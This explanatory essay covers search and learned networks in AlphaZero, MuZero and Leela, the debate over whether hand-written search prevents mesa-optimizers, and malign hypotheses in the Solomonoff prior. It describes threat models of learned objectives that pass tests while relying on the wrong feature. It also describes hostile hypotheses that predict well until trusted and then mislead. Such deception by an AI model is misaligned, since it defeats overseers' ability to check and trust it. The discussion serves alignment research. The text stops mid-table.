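AlphaZero loses 693 Elo points when it plays from its move probabilities alone, without search, and would score about 2% against the full version. However, Leela's network without search is only 178 points below AlphaZero with search, so much of the strength AlphaZero gains from search is already in the weights of Leela's network. Ruoss and colleagues warn that programs compared in this way differ in many aspects of their training and inputs.

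The programs in the middle column still use a small explicit rule. A value network does not output a move, so the program has to score the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best score. This one-move comparison adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

Switching off the search can also understate what the network can do, because it was not trained to play alone. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) examined the strongest released chess network that plays without search, from the Leela project. It had learned to imitate how a search distributes its visits, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. Its training games also came from a player with search, so they lacked many of the positions that a weaker player reaches. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further on games it played against itself without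 search. After about two thousand steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. The understatement that this much training could correct was therefore small.

One of their control runs shows that puzzle scores can be a misleading measure of an ablation's effect on playing strength. A network that they trained on puzzles alone improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play. Ruoss and colleagues report a similar discrepancy. Leela solved 95.9% of the puzzles using its values alone and AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search, but AlphaZero was stronger by 52 Elo points in their tournament.

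### Search during training and during play

Programs like MuZero use search both in training and in play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these two uses. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They then scaled the scores so that random play was 0 and the complete program was 100.

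| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these, but not in the final test | 90.3 |
| Everywhere | 100 |

An agent that searched throughout training kept about nine tenths of its performance after it stopped searching, so most of the benefit of search was already in its weights. Search during training gives the network better answers to imitate and leads the agent into more useful situations to learn from.

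The median does not show how much the effect of search varied between tasks. In the final test, search made little difference in most tasks, but it was crucial in go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments do not require much sophisticated reasoning. If the rule is found to contribute little, the reason may therefore be that the task requires little such reasoning.

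### Changing the search budget

Researchers can also keep the search and vary how long it runs. If performance rises steadily with the number of simulations, the search is still finding things that the network misses.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, and its play kept improving when they allowed it up to 10 seconds. In Atari games, more search improved play only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played these games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's move probabilities.

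Too much search can even lower performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal budget. They suspected that errors in the learned model build up over long imagined sequences. A flat or falling curve could therefore mean either that the network already contains everything search could add, or that the search relies on predictions too poor to be useful.

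### Replacing the learned estimates

To separate these two explanations, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned model of the game with the actual simulator, a perfect model, and kept the learned values and move probabilities. The median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

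Next they kept the estimates but replaced the search with breadth-first search, which tries all moves in order and ignores the move probabilities. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest learned value. This did substantially worse than following the network's move probabilities with no search.

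Hamrick and colleagues' explanation is that the value function is least reliable for moves that the agent rarely makes, because few of them appeared in its training. Taking the maximum makes this worse, since an overestimated move is more likely to be chosen. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids the problem because the move probabilities steer it towards familiar positions. Adversaries have exploited the same weakness in strong Go programs by leading them into positions that their networks evaluate incorrectly.

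In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues call the general problem an algorithmic bottleneck, because a planning algorithm cannot recover from a network's bad numerical estimates.

The percentages from an ablation measure only what a component adds when everything else is in place. In these results, the same value function supports excellent play under one search and very poor play under another, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the performance to either the search or the network.

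To test whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pacman, then tested them on new mazes. With the perfect simulator, search helped somewhat, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and eventually fell as the search grew. Millidge's argument that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour depends on the optimizer being able to evaluate the unfamiliar situations it reaches. These agents used a learned evaluation, which did not generalise well enough.

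### Replacing the objective

Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training objective. Normally the network learns to match the results of the search. In the altered version, the agent did not search, and the network used Q-learning, a standard method of learning each action's long-run reward directly from experience. With the same network size and amount of training, this version learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Both agents played under the same scoring rules, so the experiment supports the view that search provides better training material, though only for one game.

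Another test is to change the agent's goal, but the table of hand-written and learned parts shows why this is hard to do with MuZero. AlphaZero's search contains at least one hand-written judgement, the result of a finished game. MuZero's network predicts all rewards and values, even for games that are over. Its search code therefore contains no score that a programmer could edit, and a new goal would require new training.

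### Why the boundary moves

AlphaZero's training deliberately transfers the work of the search into the network. After each game, gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

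Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but a search of 800 simulations visits them 200, 560 and 40 times. The network alone would play A, while the search plays B. Training pushes the three probabilities towards the shares of visits, which are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. After training, the network picks B without searching, and the next search starts from better probabilities and can look further ahead.

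In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by more training. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and tested some of them on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. If one network needs a tree of 450 positions to reach some rating, a network with ten times the training needs about 30, and one with a hundred times the training needs about 2. Jones notes that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions for every position that might arise. Training therefore takes far more computation, but the agent then needs less for every move it makes.

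A network can also learn from another program's search. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies heavily on search, to evaluate 15.3 billion combinations of positions and moves. They then trained a network of 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. Memorising them would not be enough to play well, because most chess games soon reach new positions. The network reached a tournament rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations. Its rating in fast online games against humans was 2895, but this is not comparable with the tournament ratings because the opponents were so different. Ruoss and colleagues wrote that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach".

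The network's weakness shows in won positions, where many moves have a predicted chance of winning close to 100%. Because the network has no record of its earlier moves, it can alternate between several winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues therefore gave their "searchless" player a little search to finish its games. When the top five moves all score above 99%, the program consults Stockfish and plays the one Stockfish chooses.

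The transfer has continued since then. Miłosz and colleagues started from a network that uses the *Chessformer* design (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) and learned from the visit counts of Leela's searches. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network, playing without search, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues think "grandmaster" overstates the evidence for such networks and prefer "master", because nobody has tested them in long tournament games.

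Search is still useful at the top level of chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which search. A better network makes the same amount of search more effective. When Monroe and colleagues built their network into the complete Leela program, the program gained more than 100 Elo points and won tournaments against Stockfish.

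Something similar is happening with language models. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model trained to learn from slower models, which reason step by step before answering. Given a case involving a damaged parcel and four possible responses, it returns a probability for each response in a single pass, such as 0.64 for a refund. A user who sees only those probabilities cannot tell how much reasoning went into the training.

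### A language model with the rule in code

In the game programs, the rule and the networks were designed together. A more recent kind of hybrid adds an explicit rule to an existing language model. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built a system in which the model supplies probabilities and preferences and ordinary code makes the decision. For a farmer choosing which fruit to plant, it works as follows:

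1. The model lists unknown factors that matter, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each.
2. The model rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code turns the ratings into probabilities, treating the factors as independent.
3. Code draws possible futures from these probabilities and pairs each of them with each fruit. The model ranks the pairs in small batches, and a standard statistical method converts the rankings into utilities.
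4. Code averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the highest.

Only the last step uses the explicit rule from the bridge example. The model's probabilities already take the evidence into account, so the system never applies Bayes' theorem.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 planting problems and 120 problems about which stock to buy for a month. Its best versions chose the best option in 73.3% of the planting problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, then a new model trained to reason at length, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when it made the choice itself, at a similar price per problem. DeLLMa ran on a different model, GPT-4, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. DeLLMa also did better in a fairer comparison, against a version in which GPT-4 named the unknown factors, estimated how likely they were and then chose for itself, especially when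 there were many options.

The 240 test problems are less varied than their number suggests. The 120 planting problems cover every combination of two or more from the same seven fruits, and all depend on the prices and yields of a single year. The best fruit appears in 63 of them, and the second best is the right answer in another 31, so a method that reliably identified just those two would get at least 78% right. The stock problems likewise involve seven stocks and one month. DeLLMa's lead could reflect a few good judgements that each affect the score on many problems.

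Replacing the learned estimates shows more clearly where the gain came from. Liu and colleagues discarded the model's probabilities and treated all values of each factor as equally likely. With GPT-4, accuracy on the planting problems fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two problems out of 120. These runs used fewer samples than the best version. With Claude 3, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.5%. For GPT-4, the probabilities contributed very little. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare outcomes in many specific futures and letting code average the results.

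The utilities are also the model's interpretation of what the user wants. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human annotators, who were the researchers themselves, on 70.4% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with one another on 77.5%. The code will maximise a utility even if it is wrong, but the design lets a user read the probabilities and utilities and find out which of them led to a decision.

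More recent work examines whether a language model can do the last step itself. A prompt in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) shows the model how to compare a sure loss of 50 with a 20% risk of losing 300. The risk has an expected value of −60, so the sure loss is better.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same decision in three forms: act if the probability is above one third, act on the basis that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet at odds of 2 to 1. These are equivalent for an expected utility maximiser. If the probability is p, the expected loss is 2p from not acting and 1 − p from acting, and these are equal when p is one third. Code that applies the formula to a given probability will treat all three forms alike. If a model's choices depend on the wording, something other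 than the rule is influencing them.

### Planning inside the value function

All these methods change a part that researchers can identify in advance, such as the search code, the budget or an estimate. They cannot show how a network arrives at its estimates, and a value function can contain a great deal of planning.

If the value function in expectimax were exact, a search one step deep would choose the same action as a search to the end of the game, because the value of the next situation would already include everything that follows from it. Suppose a delivery robot searches one junction ahead and uses a trained value function to estimate what comes after. In training, robots that kept their batteries full delivered more parcels over a month, so the network gives high values to junctions near a charging station. The robot will make detours past the station, although its search covers only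 a minute of driving and its code contains no rule about charging. Reducing the depth of an agent's search therefore does not necessarily stop it from acting towards long-term outcomes.

The network could produce those values by using a stored shortcut from "near a station" to "good", or by working out consequences internally each time it runs. If the outputs are the same either way, every ablation in this section will give the same result for both. The 90.3% that MuZero kept without search is compatible with either.

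Internal planning of this kind is technically possible. Deac and colleagues trained a network to imitate the steps of value iteration, a classical planning algorithm, and built it into an agent. Ordinary code lays out a small tree of possible futures, but the network evaluates them in its hidden layers, where no single number represents the value of a future. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents a chess network that looks ahead without explicit search.

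Ruoss and colleagues found a hint that their network might do something similar. A search repeats the same operation many times, and a network has to carry out such repetitions in successive layers. With the total number of weights held constant, networks of 8 and 16 layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for 2 layers and 41% for 4. We would expect this if the network carries out some steps of a search, but deeper networks are also better at many tasks that involve no search. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to examine the computation inside the network. They have done this with a Leela network and found signs of look-ahead.

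## Does writing the optimizer by hand keep training from producing another?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that programmers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by writing the search by hand. In their design, ordinary code does the searching and the network supplies only the objective, much as AlphaZero's tree search relies on learned values. They argued that the stronger the programmed search, the less searching the network needs to do internally, so it may have little to gain from learning a search of its own. They gave the idea a single paragraph and said only that it might help.

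The chess program Leela offers a partial test, because its developers built its networks for use with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that one of these networks also looks ahead internally. A programmed search therefore does not reliably prevent learned look-ahead, and the network's training may even have encouraged it.

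### Dividing up the bits

Hubinger and colleagues reason from a simple model of where optimisation takes place. They measure optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it by searching each time it acts.

Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Teaching the network to do x bits of search each time it acts uses up f(x) of the training bits. The other P − f(x) go into tuning, and training has to spread them over all N situations. The search does not have to be spread out, because the network always applies it to the situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

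(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

The model assumes that training finds the x that maximises this total. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays constant, so variety favours learned search.

Take P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x, and let x be at most 20, because a network can do only so much computation before it has to act. The total is then

(1000 − 10x) ÷ N + x = 1000 ÷ N + x × (1 − 10 ÷ N)

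Adding one bit of learned search takes 10 ÷ N bits away from tuning, so the total increases only when N exceeds 10. Then the best choice is to use the full 20 bits of learned search.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits per situation from tuning alone | Bits per situation with 20 bits of learned search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.8 |

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Evolution has to divide its tuning of a plant among all the situations the plant may encounter, so the plant's responses stay simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response to the particular situation it faces.

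### Adding a programmed search to the model

Suppose a task with N = 100 needs 28 bits in every situation. Tuning alone supplies 10, so a network without a hand-written search has to learn the full 20-bit search to reach 28. If programmers add a search worth 18 bits, tuning can supply the remaining 10, and the network doesn't need to learn its own search.

This works only because the task needs no more than 28 bits. If extra bits always improve the score, the total becomes

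(1000 − 10x) ÷ 100 + x + 18

The 18 is a constant, so the best x is still 20. Adding a programmed search to the formula does not by itself reduce the benefit of a learned one. The argument about hand-written search therefore needs another assumption. One option is that useful performance has a ceiling, as in tic-tac-toe, where a player who never loses cannot improve much. Another is that the two searches overlap. If they find exactly the same things, only the stronger one affects performance.

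| Agent, with N = 100 | Tuning | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search only | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Programmed search only | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Both, finding different things | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Both, finding the same things | 8 | 20 | 28 |

If the two searches overlap completely, learning a search gains nothing here, and it would lower the total if the programmed search were worth more than 18 bits. Real searches probably overlap in part. For example, two chess searches will both find an easy checkmate, but a programmed search that stops after four moves could benefit from a network that looks two moves further.

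The model also assumes that learning to search is equally hard in every environment, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same everywhere. In the comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader called this plainly false for any optimizer less general than AIXI, because practical searches depend on knowledge of their subject, which the network also has to learn. One of the paper's authors replied that environments differ mainly in how much search they need, and less in how hard the search is to learn. The reader had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

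The result depends heavily on how much extra training each kind of situation requires. If each bit of search uses 10 training bits for the general method, plus c more for each of the N kinds of situation, the gain per bit is 1 − 10 ÷ N − c. With c = 0.5, learned search gives a net gain only when N exceeds 20, instead of 10. With c = 1 or more, it never gives a net gain, however varied the environment is.

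N is also hard to count, because tasks that share most of their solution amount to far fewer than N separate situations. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks by predicting text in the same way each time.

Variety might also influence what an agent pursues. In the model, a general search is worth learning because it helps in every situation. Seeking reward could likewise be worth learning because it would help in every training environment. Writing the search by hand would not prevent this if the objective is learned, since the agent could still acquire a value function that gives high scores to whatever looks likely to bring reward.

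### Where the programmed search stops

Hubinger and colleagues doubted that heuristics alone could master chess. They thought a network that played well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A commenter disagreed, expecting that a large enough network with enough training could reach any level of play as a huge collection of heuristics. The commenter suspected that even if one network appeared to be searching, a larger one with the same training would not.

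Another commenter responded with a game that seems to require search. The game starts with an empty string of text. On each turn a player adds A or B, and then the hash function SHA-256 replaces the string with a random-looking one. The first player wins if the string's first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. Players can't use patterns in the current string to work out which letter is better. But there are only 2^10 = 1,024 ways to play ten turns, and a program can check them all. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

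In this game, the programmed search reaches the end, so there is nothing left for a network to do. A chess search usually stops long before the end and uses a network to evaluate the position it has reached. The value of that position depends on what both players could do next, so evaluating it is a version of the original problem. The network's estimates will be better if it can work out even a few of the following moves. Learned look-ahead is therefore still useful, starting from the positions where the programmed search stops.

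Limits on computing time, however, make training less likely to produce another optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a penalty on slow networks would favour stored heuristics over internal search. A tree search runs its network hundreds of times for a single move, which gives developers a reason to keep the network small and fast. A small network has fewer layers in which to carry out a calculation with many steps.

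### Does the danger need a learned search?

Even if a programmed search kept networks from learning their own, the agent would not necessarily be safe. One commenter asked how a programmed search could help, given that the risk comes from a wrong internal objective. The reply was that it might prevent mesa-optimization altogether, but would not improve a mesa-optimizer's objective.

The same commenter then asked why the search has to be learned, when a learned objective seems to be enough. Under the paper's definitions, an agent with a hand-written search is not a mesa-optimizer, but it can still go wrong in the way the maze example illustrates. Suppose programmers write the route planner and train a network to score the places the agent could reach. If the network learns to give high scores to red things instead of doors, the planner will find excellent routes to the wrong objects, just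 as a learned search would.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, replied that the main benefit of a hand-written search is access to the objective. The programmer knows which network produces the scores and can train it directly towards a chosen goal or force it to have a certain form. If the search is learned as well, someone first has to find which of the network's weights represent the objective.

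In the maze, this access lets programmers catch the mistake before the agent takes a step, by showing the scoring network a blue door and a red vase and comparing the two scores. But they have to think of testing a red vase. Mikulik acknowledged that the learned objective could still be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. A score also shows how highly the network rates a place, but not why, so the network can score every test correctly while relying on the wrong feature.

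Mikulik's argument also depends on no further optimizer developing inside the learned parts. If the scoring network does its own planning, the programmer can still read its scores, but the objective behind them is as hard to find as before.

### Would a second planner develop inside the first?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects Mikulik's condition to hold in most cases. He works on agents in which a learned world model proposes plans and a learned value function scores them, within a framework written by programmers. He points out that DeepMind programmed AlphaGo's tree search, so no general-purpose network had to discover it. He therefore doubts that a planner good enough to compete would develop by itself.

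The argument is mostly about what training is likely to find. Programmers who want a world model will choose a network and a training method that are good at producing accurate predictions. A complete planner needs much more, including ways to propose plans, judge them and learn from the results. Byrnes thinks that searching over arbitrary programs would be an extremely inefficient way to build a planner, particularly when programmers have already built one. Hubinger and colleagues add that gradient descent works in small steps, so it can find a complicated algorithm only if the unfinished versions already help. An unfinished planner may not help an agent that already has a working one.

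One critic imagined a planner with goals of its own developing inside the part that proposes plans. If it were more capable than the value function, it could propose plans that score highly without being good. Byrnes considered this unlikely, and the critic went on to describe a more gradual route, in which no separate planner has to appear:

1. The world model learns to predict how well each plan will serve the agent's goals, as part of predicting everything else.
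2. These predictions turn out to be more accurate than the value function's own estimates.
3. Training adjusts the value function until it mostly repeats them.

The hand-written code still selects the plan with the highest score. But the score now comes from a calculation inside the world model, based on whatever goals the world model attributes to the agent.

Byrnes answered that the value function handles thoughts about goals like any other thoughts. It adds up good and bad associations from past rewards, so a kind of thought that keeps leading to poor results will lose its high score. This answer is reasonable when rewards arrive soon and often. It is weaker for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, because past rewards then provide little evidence about whether the prediction is right. Neither side had experimental evidence.

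Predicting people might also give a world model some ability to plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system able to reason about how people pursue goals could probably reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. A hand-written route planner does not remove this possibility, because a delivery robot still has to predict where a cyclist is heading. One commenter countered that a system that can reason about photosynthesis usually cannot photosynthesise, and that a system that can reason about arithmetic may be able to do sums but could use different machinery for each. Even if the robot's world model does plan, it plans the cyclist's journey, and something in training would still have to connect that planning to the robot's own actions.

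### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied one of Leela's networks without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move, they selected about 22,500 that this network solves and a smaller Leela network does not, since simple heuristics are less likely to be enough for these.

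In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

First they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered the network's preference but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the internal values of one square with those from the altered position. Doing this at layer 10 for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) was equivalent, on average, to reducing the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, was equivalent on average to a fall from 50% to about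 37%.

Next, they looked at how information travels between squares. One component in a late layer often carries it from the square of the third move to the square of the first, where the network uses it to choose its immediate move. They set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

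The network also has groups of components that follow how particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook components from carrying information away from the square the rook had moved to. In puzzles that continued past the third move, blocking the matching components had an effect of that size or larger 60% of the time. Blocking components for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to use the rook components to work out what the rook would do on its new square.

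Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the square of the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. This shows that the information is present, while the first two experiments show that the network uses it.

The results apply to difficult puzzles that the network gets right, and many of these involve sacrifices. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

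In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. These findings bring the network closer to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, though it would also have to score the alternatives against an explicit objective.

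### Why the programmed search did not prevent it

The likely explanation is that the network learned to imitate Leela's search. Developers trained it on the output of tree searches guided by an earlier network. As in AlphaZero's training, the score depended on how closely the network's output matched the search's visits to each move, not on how well the network would play with a search added on top.

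In the bits model, the 18 bits of programmed search did not count towards the 28 that the network needed. They were part of the answer it had to reproduce, so training rewarded the network for doing as much of the search's work as possible in a single pass. This kind of training makes learned look-ahead more useful.

A programmed search can reduce the work a network learns to do only if training scores the two together. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent that runs a built-in tree search as part of calculating the value of each action. Its learned parts are therefore trained on the results the search produces with them. Looking for additional look-ahead inside such an agent would test the 2019 argument more directly than studying Leela does. An even better experiment would train the same network with and without the built-in search and compare the two. Jenner and colleagues had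 no such pair, so their results cannot show how much look-ahead Leela's network would have learned otherwise.

Leela also does not contain the kind of rival planner that Byrnes doubts. The learned look-ahead is useful, but the network alone is much weaker than the full program, and none of these experiments found a goal that conflicts with choosing good moves. The experiments do show that training can produce working pieces of a planner alongside a complete one.

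### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

An algorithm found inside a network does not necessarily control the network's output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final step of the same Leela network to its internal values after each layer, to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gives the right move but the final output is wrong.

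The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on them, the square of the third move was again unusually important, and a classifier could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers give more weight to safe play, which is sensible in most games.

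To test whether this habit was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the values in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129. They did not establish exactly how the network implements its preference for safety, but the experiment supports the view that a learned heuristic was overriding the look-ahead.

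When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training objective therefore did not cause the network's errors. The network would have learned the right answer if such positions had come up in training, but they probably never did.

The programmed search can also correct the mistake during play, but it needs more simulations because the network's low probability for the right move steers the search toward other moves. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so even a very small explicit rule that compared just those two positions would nearly always reject the network's choice. A hand-written search can therefore bring out abilities that a network has but does not show, and developers who test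 the network by itself may underestimate what the complete agent can do.

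## Can exact Bayesian updating give influence to hostile hypotheses?

A second optimizer can get into an agent through Bayesian updating as well as through training. If the agent updates over a long enough list of hypotheses, some of them will describe worlds that contain intelligent beings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that such beings could have a reason to make their hypothesis predict well, wait until the agent relied on it, and then mislead the agent. A hypothesis that works this way is hostile. Researchers call it "malign", or sometimes a "daemon".

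Christiano's argument depends on which hypotheses the agent considers and how much weight each has at the start, not on any error in the updating. Most of the debate assumes that the agent considers the largest available set of hypotheses.

### Every program is a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction is the predicting half of AIXI, without the actions. It takes a sequence of bits, such as the output of a camera, and gives a probability for the next bit. As in AIXI, every computer program is a hypothesis, and each extra bit of length halves its prior weight. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the probability of a string x is

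M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only two programs produce them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 01011 followed by zeros. The shorter program has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the next bit is 1 instead, the 10-bit program's weight falls to zero and the 14-bit program has all the weight.

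A computer can approximate the real sum by running more programs for longer, but it can never finish because the sum has infinitely many terms. The benefit, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, is that the predictions will become accurate after enough observations from any computable source.

A program's length also depends on the language. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command that runs it. The same method works between any two general-purpose languages, so the shortest programs for a task differ in length by at most the length of a translator. If the translator takes 100 bits, a hypothesis can have up to about 10^30 times more weight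 in one language than in the other. Xu's main point is that the shortest program for a task may work indirectly, through something with quite different properties.

Philosophers have questioned whether such a prior deserves the name "universal". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, contrasts it with the "Bayesian establishment view", on which evidence justifies a conclusion only relative to a prior and no prior is universal. Defenders usually reply that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. A buildable agent may therefore lack the guarantees of the ideal one, and perhaps also some of its faults.

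### How a short program could contain an adversary

Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. A short program can run a whole universe. It needs only the laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for which part of the universe to print, known as the output channel. The prior penalises length but not running time, so the program can run for as long as life takes to evolve.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings, who gradually gain control of their surroundings.
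3. The beings discover that their physics is simple. They realise that their universe has a high weight in priors like Solomonoff's, and that somebody elsewhere may be using such a prior to make decisions.
4. They work out which output channels a short rule would pick, and write there what that user is about to observe.
5. The user's updating favours their program because its predictions are correct. At a moment that matters, they write something false that leads the user to act as they wish.

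The direct alternative to this roundabout method, a program that just describes the camera's surroundings, is less simple than it looks, because a correct physical theory does not by itself predict what one camera sees. The program also has to say where the camera is, and without a shortcut it takes about 270 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe. Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type next by simulating the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, or another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The whole universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth, because its starting state could be much simpler.

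The beings have an advantage in finding the camera. They care only about places where somebody uses the prior for an important decision, so they can ignore nearly all of space. Suppose the descriptions have these lengths in bits (the numbers are invented, except that the 130 is close to an estimate of Xu's):

| What has to be specified | Honest program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| Another universe and its output channel | 0 | 130 |
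| The user's universe | 400 | 400 |
| The user's camera within it | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 630 |

The last 500 bits counted for the hostile program represent the 1 in 2^500 chance that the beings choose to imitate this particular user, not text in the program. Because the hostile program is 70 bits shorter, it starts with about 10^21 times the weight of the honest one. But if describing the other universe takes 270 bits instead of 130, the honest program has the same advantage. The argument therefore depends on whether describing the other universe takes fewer bits than the beings save when they look for the camera, a saving that participants in the debate call the "anthropic update".

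Xu's estimate uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output channel, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess. As evidence, Xu notes that 10 live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and 12 for one that copies itself in a related game.

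Xu also estimates part of the saving, suggesting that perhaps one user in a million to one in a billion has chosen a language that suits the beings' universe, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these factors save 30 to 40 bits, well short of 128, so even on Xu's numbers the beings also need a large saving from not having to search all of space for the user.

### The morning that matters

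Suppose the bridge robot has three hypotheses about ice. The honest one predicts correctly every morning. The hostile one predicts correctly for twenty mornings, then predicts a clear bridge on the twenty-first, when the bridge is iced. The third gives ice a probability of one half every morning. The hostile hypothesis is written as a program two bits shorter than the honest one, so it starts with four times the weight.

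| Mornings so far | Honest | Hostile | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
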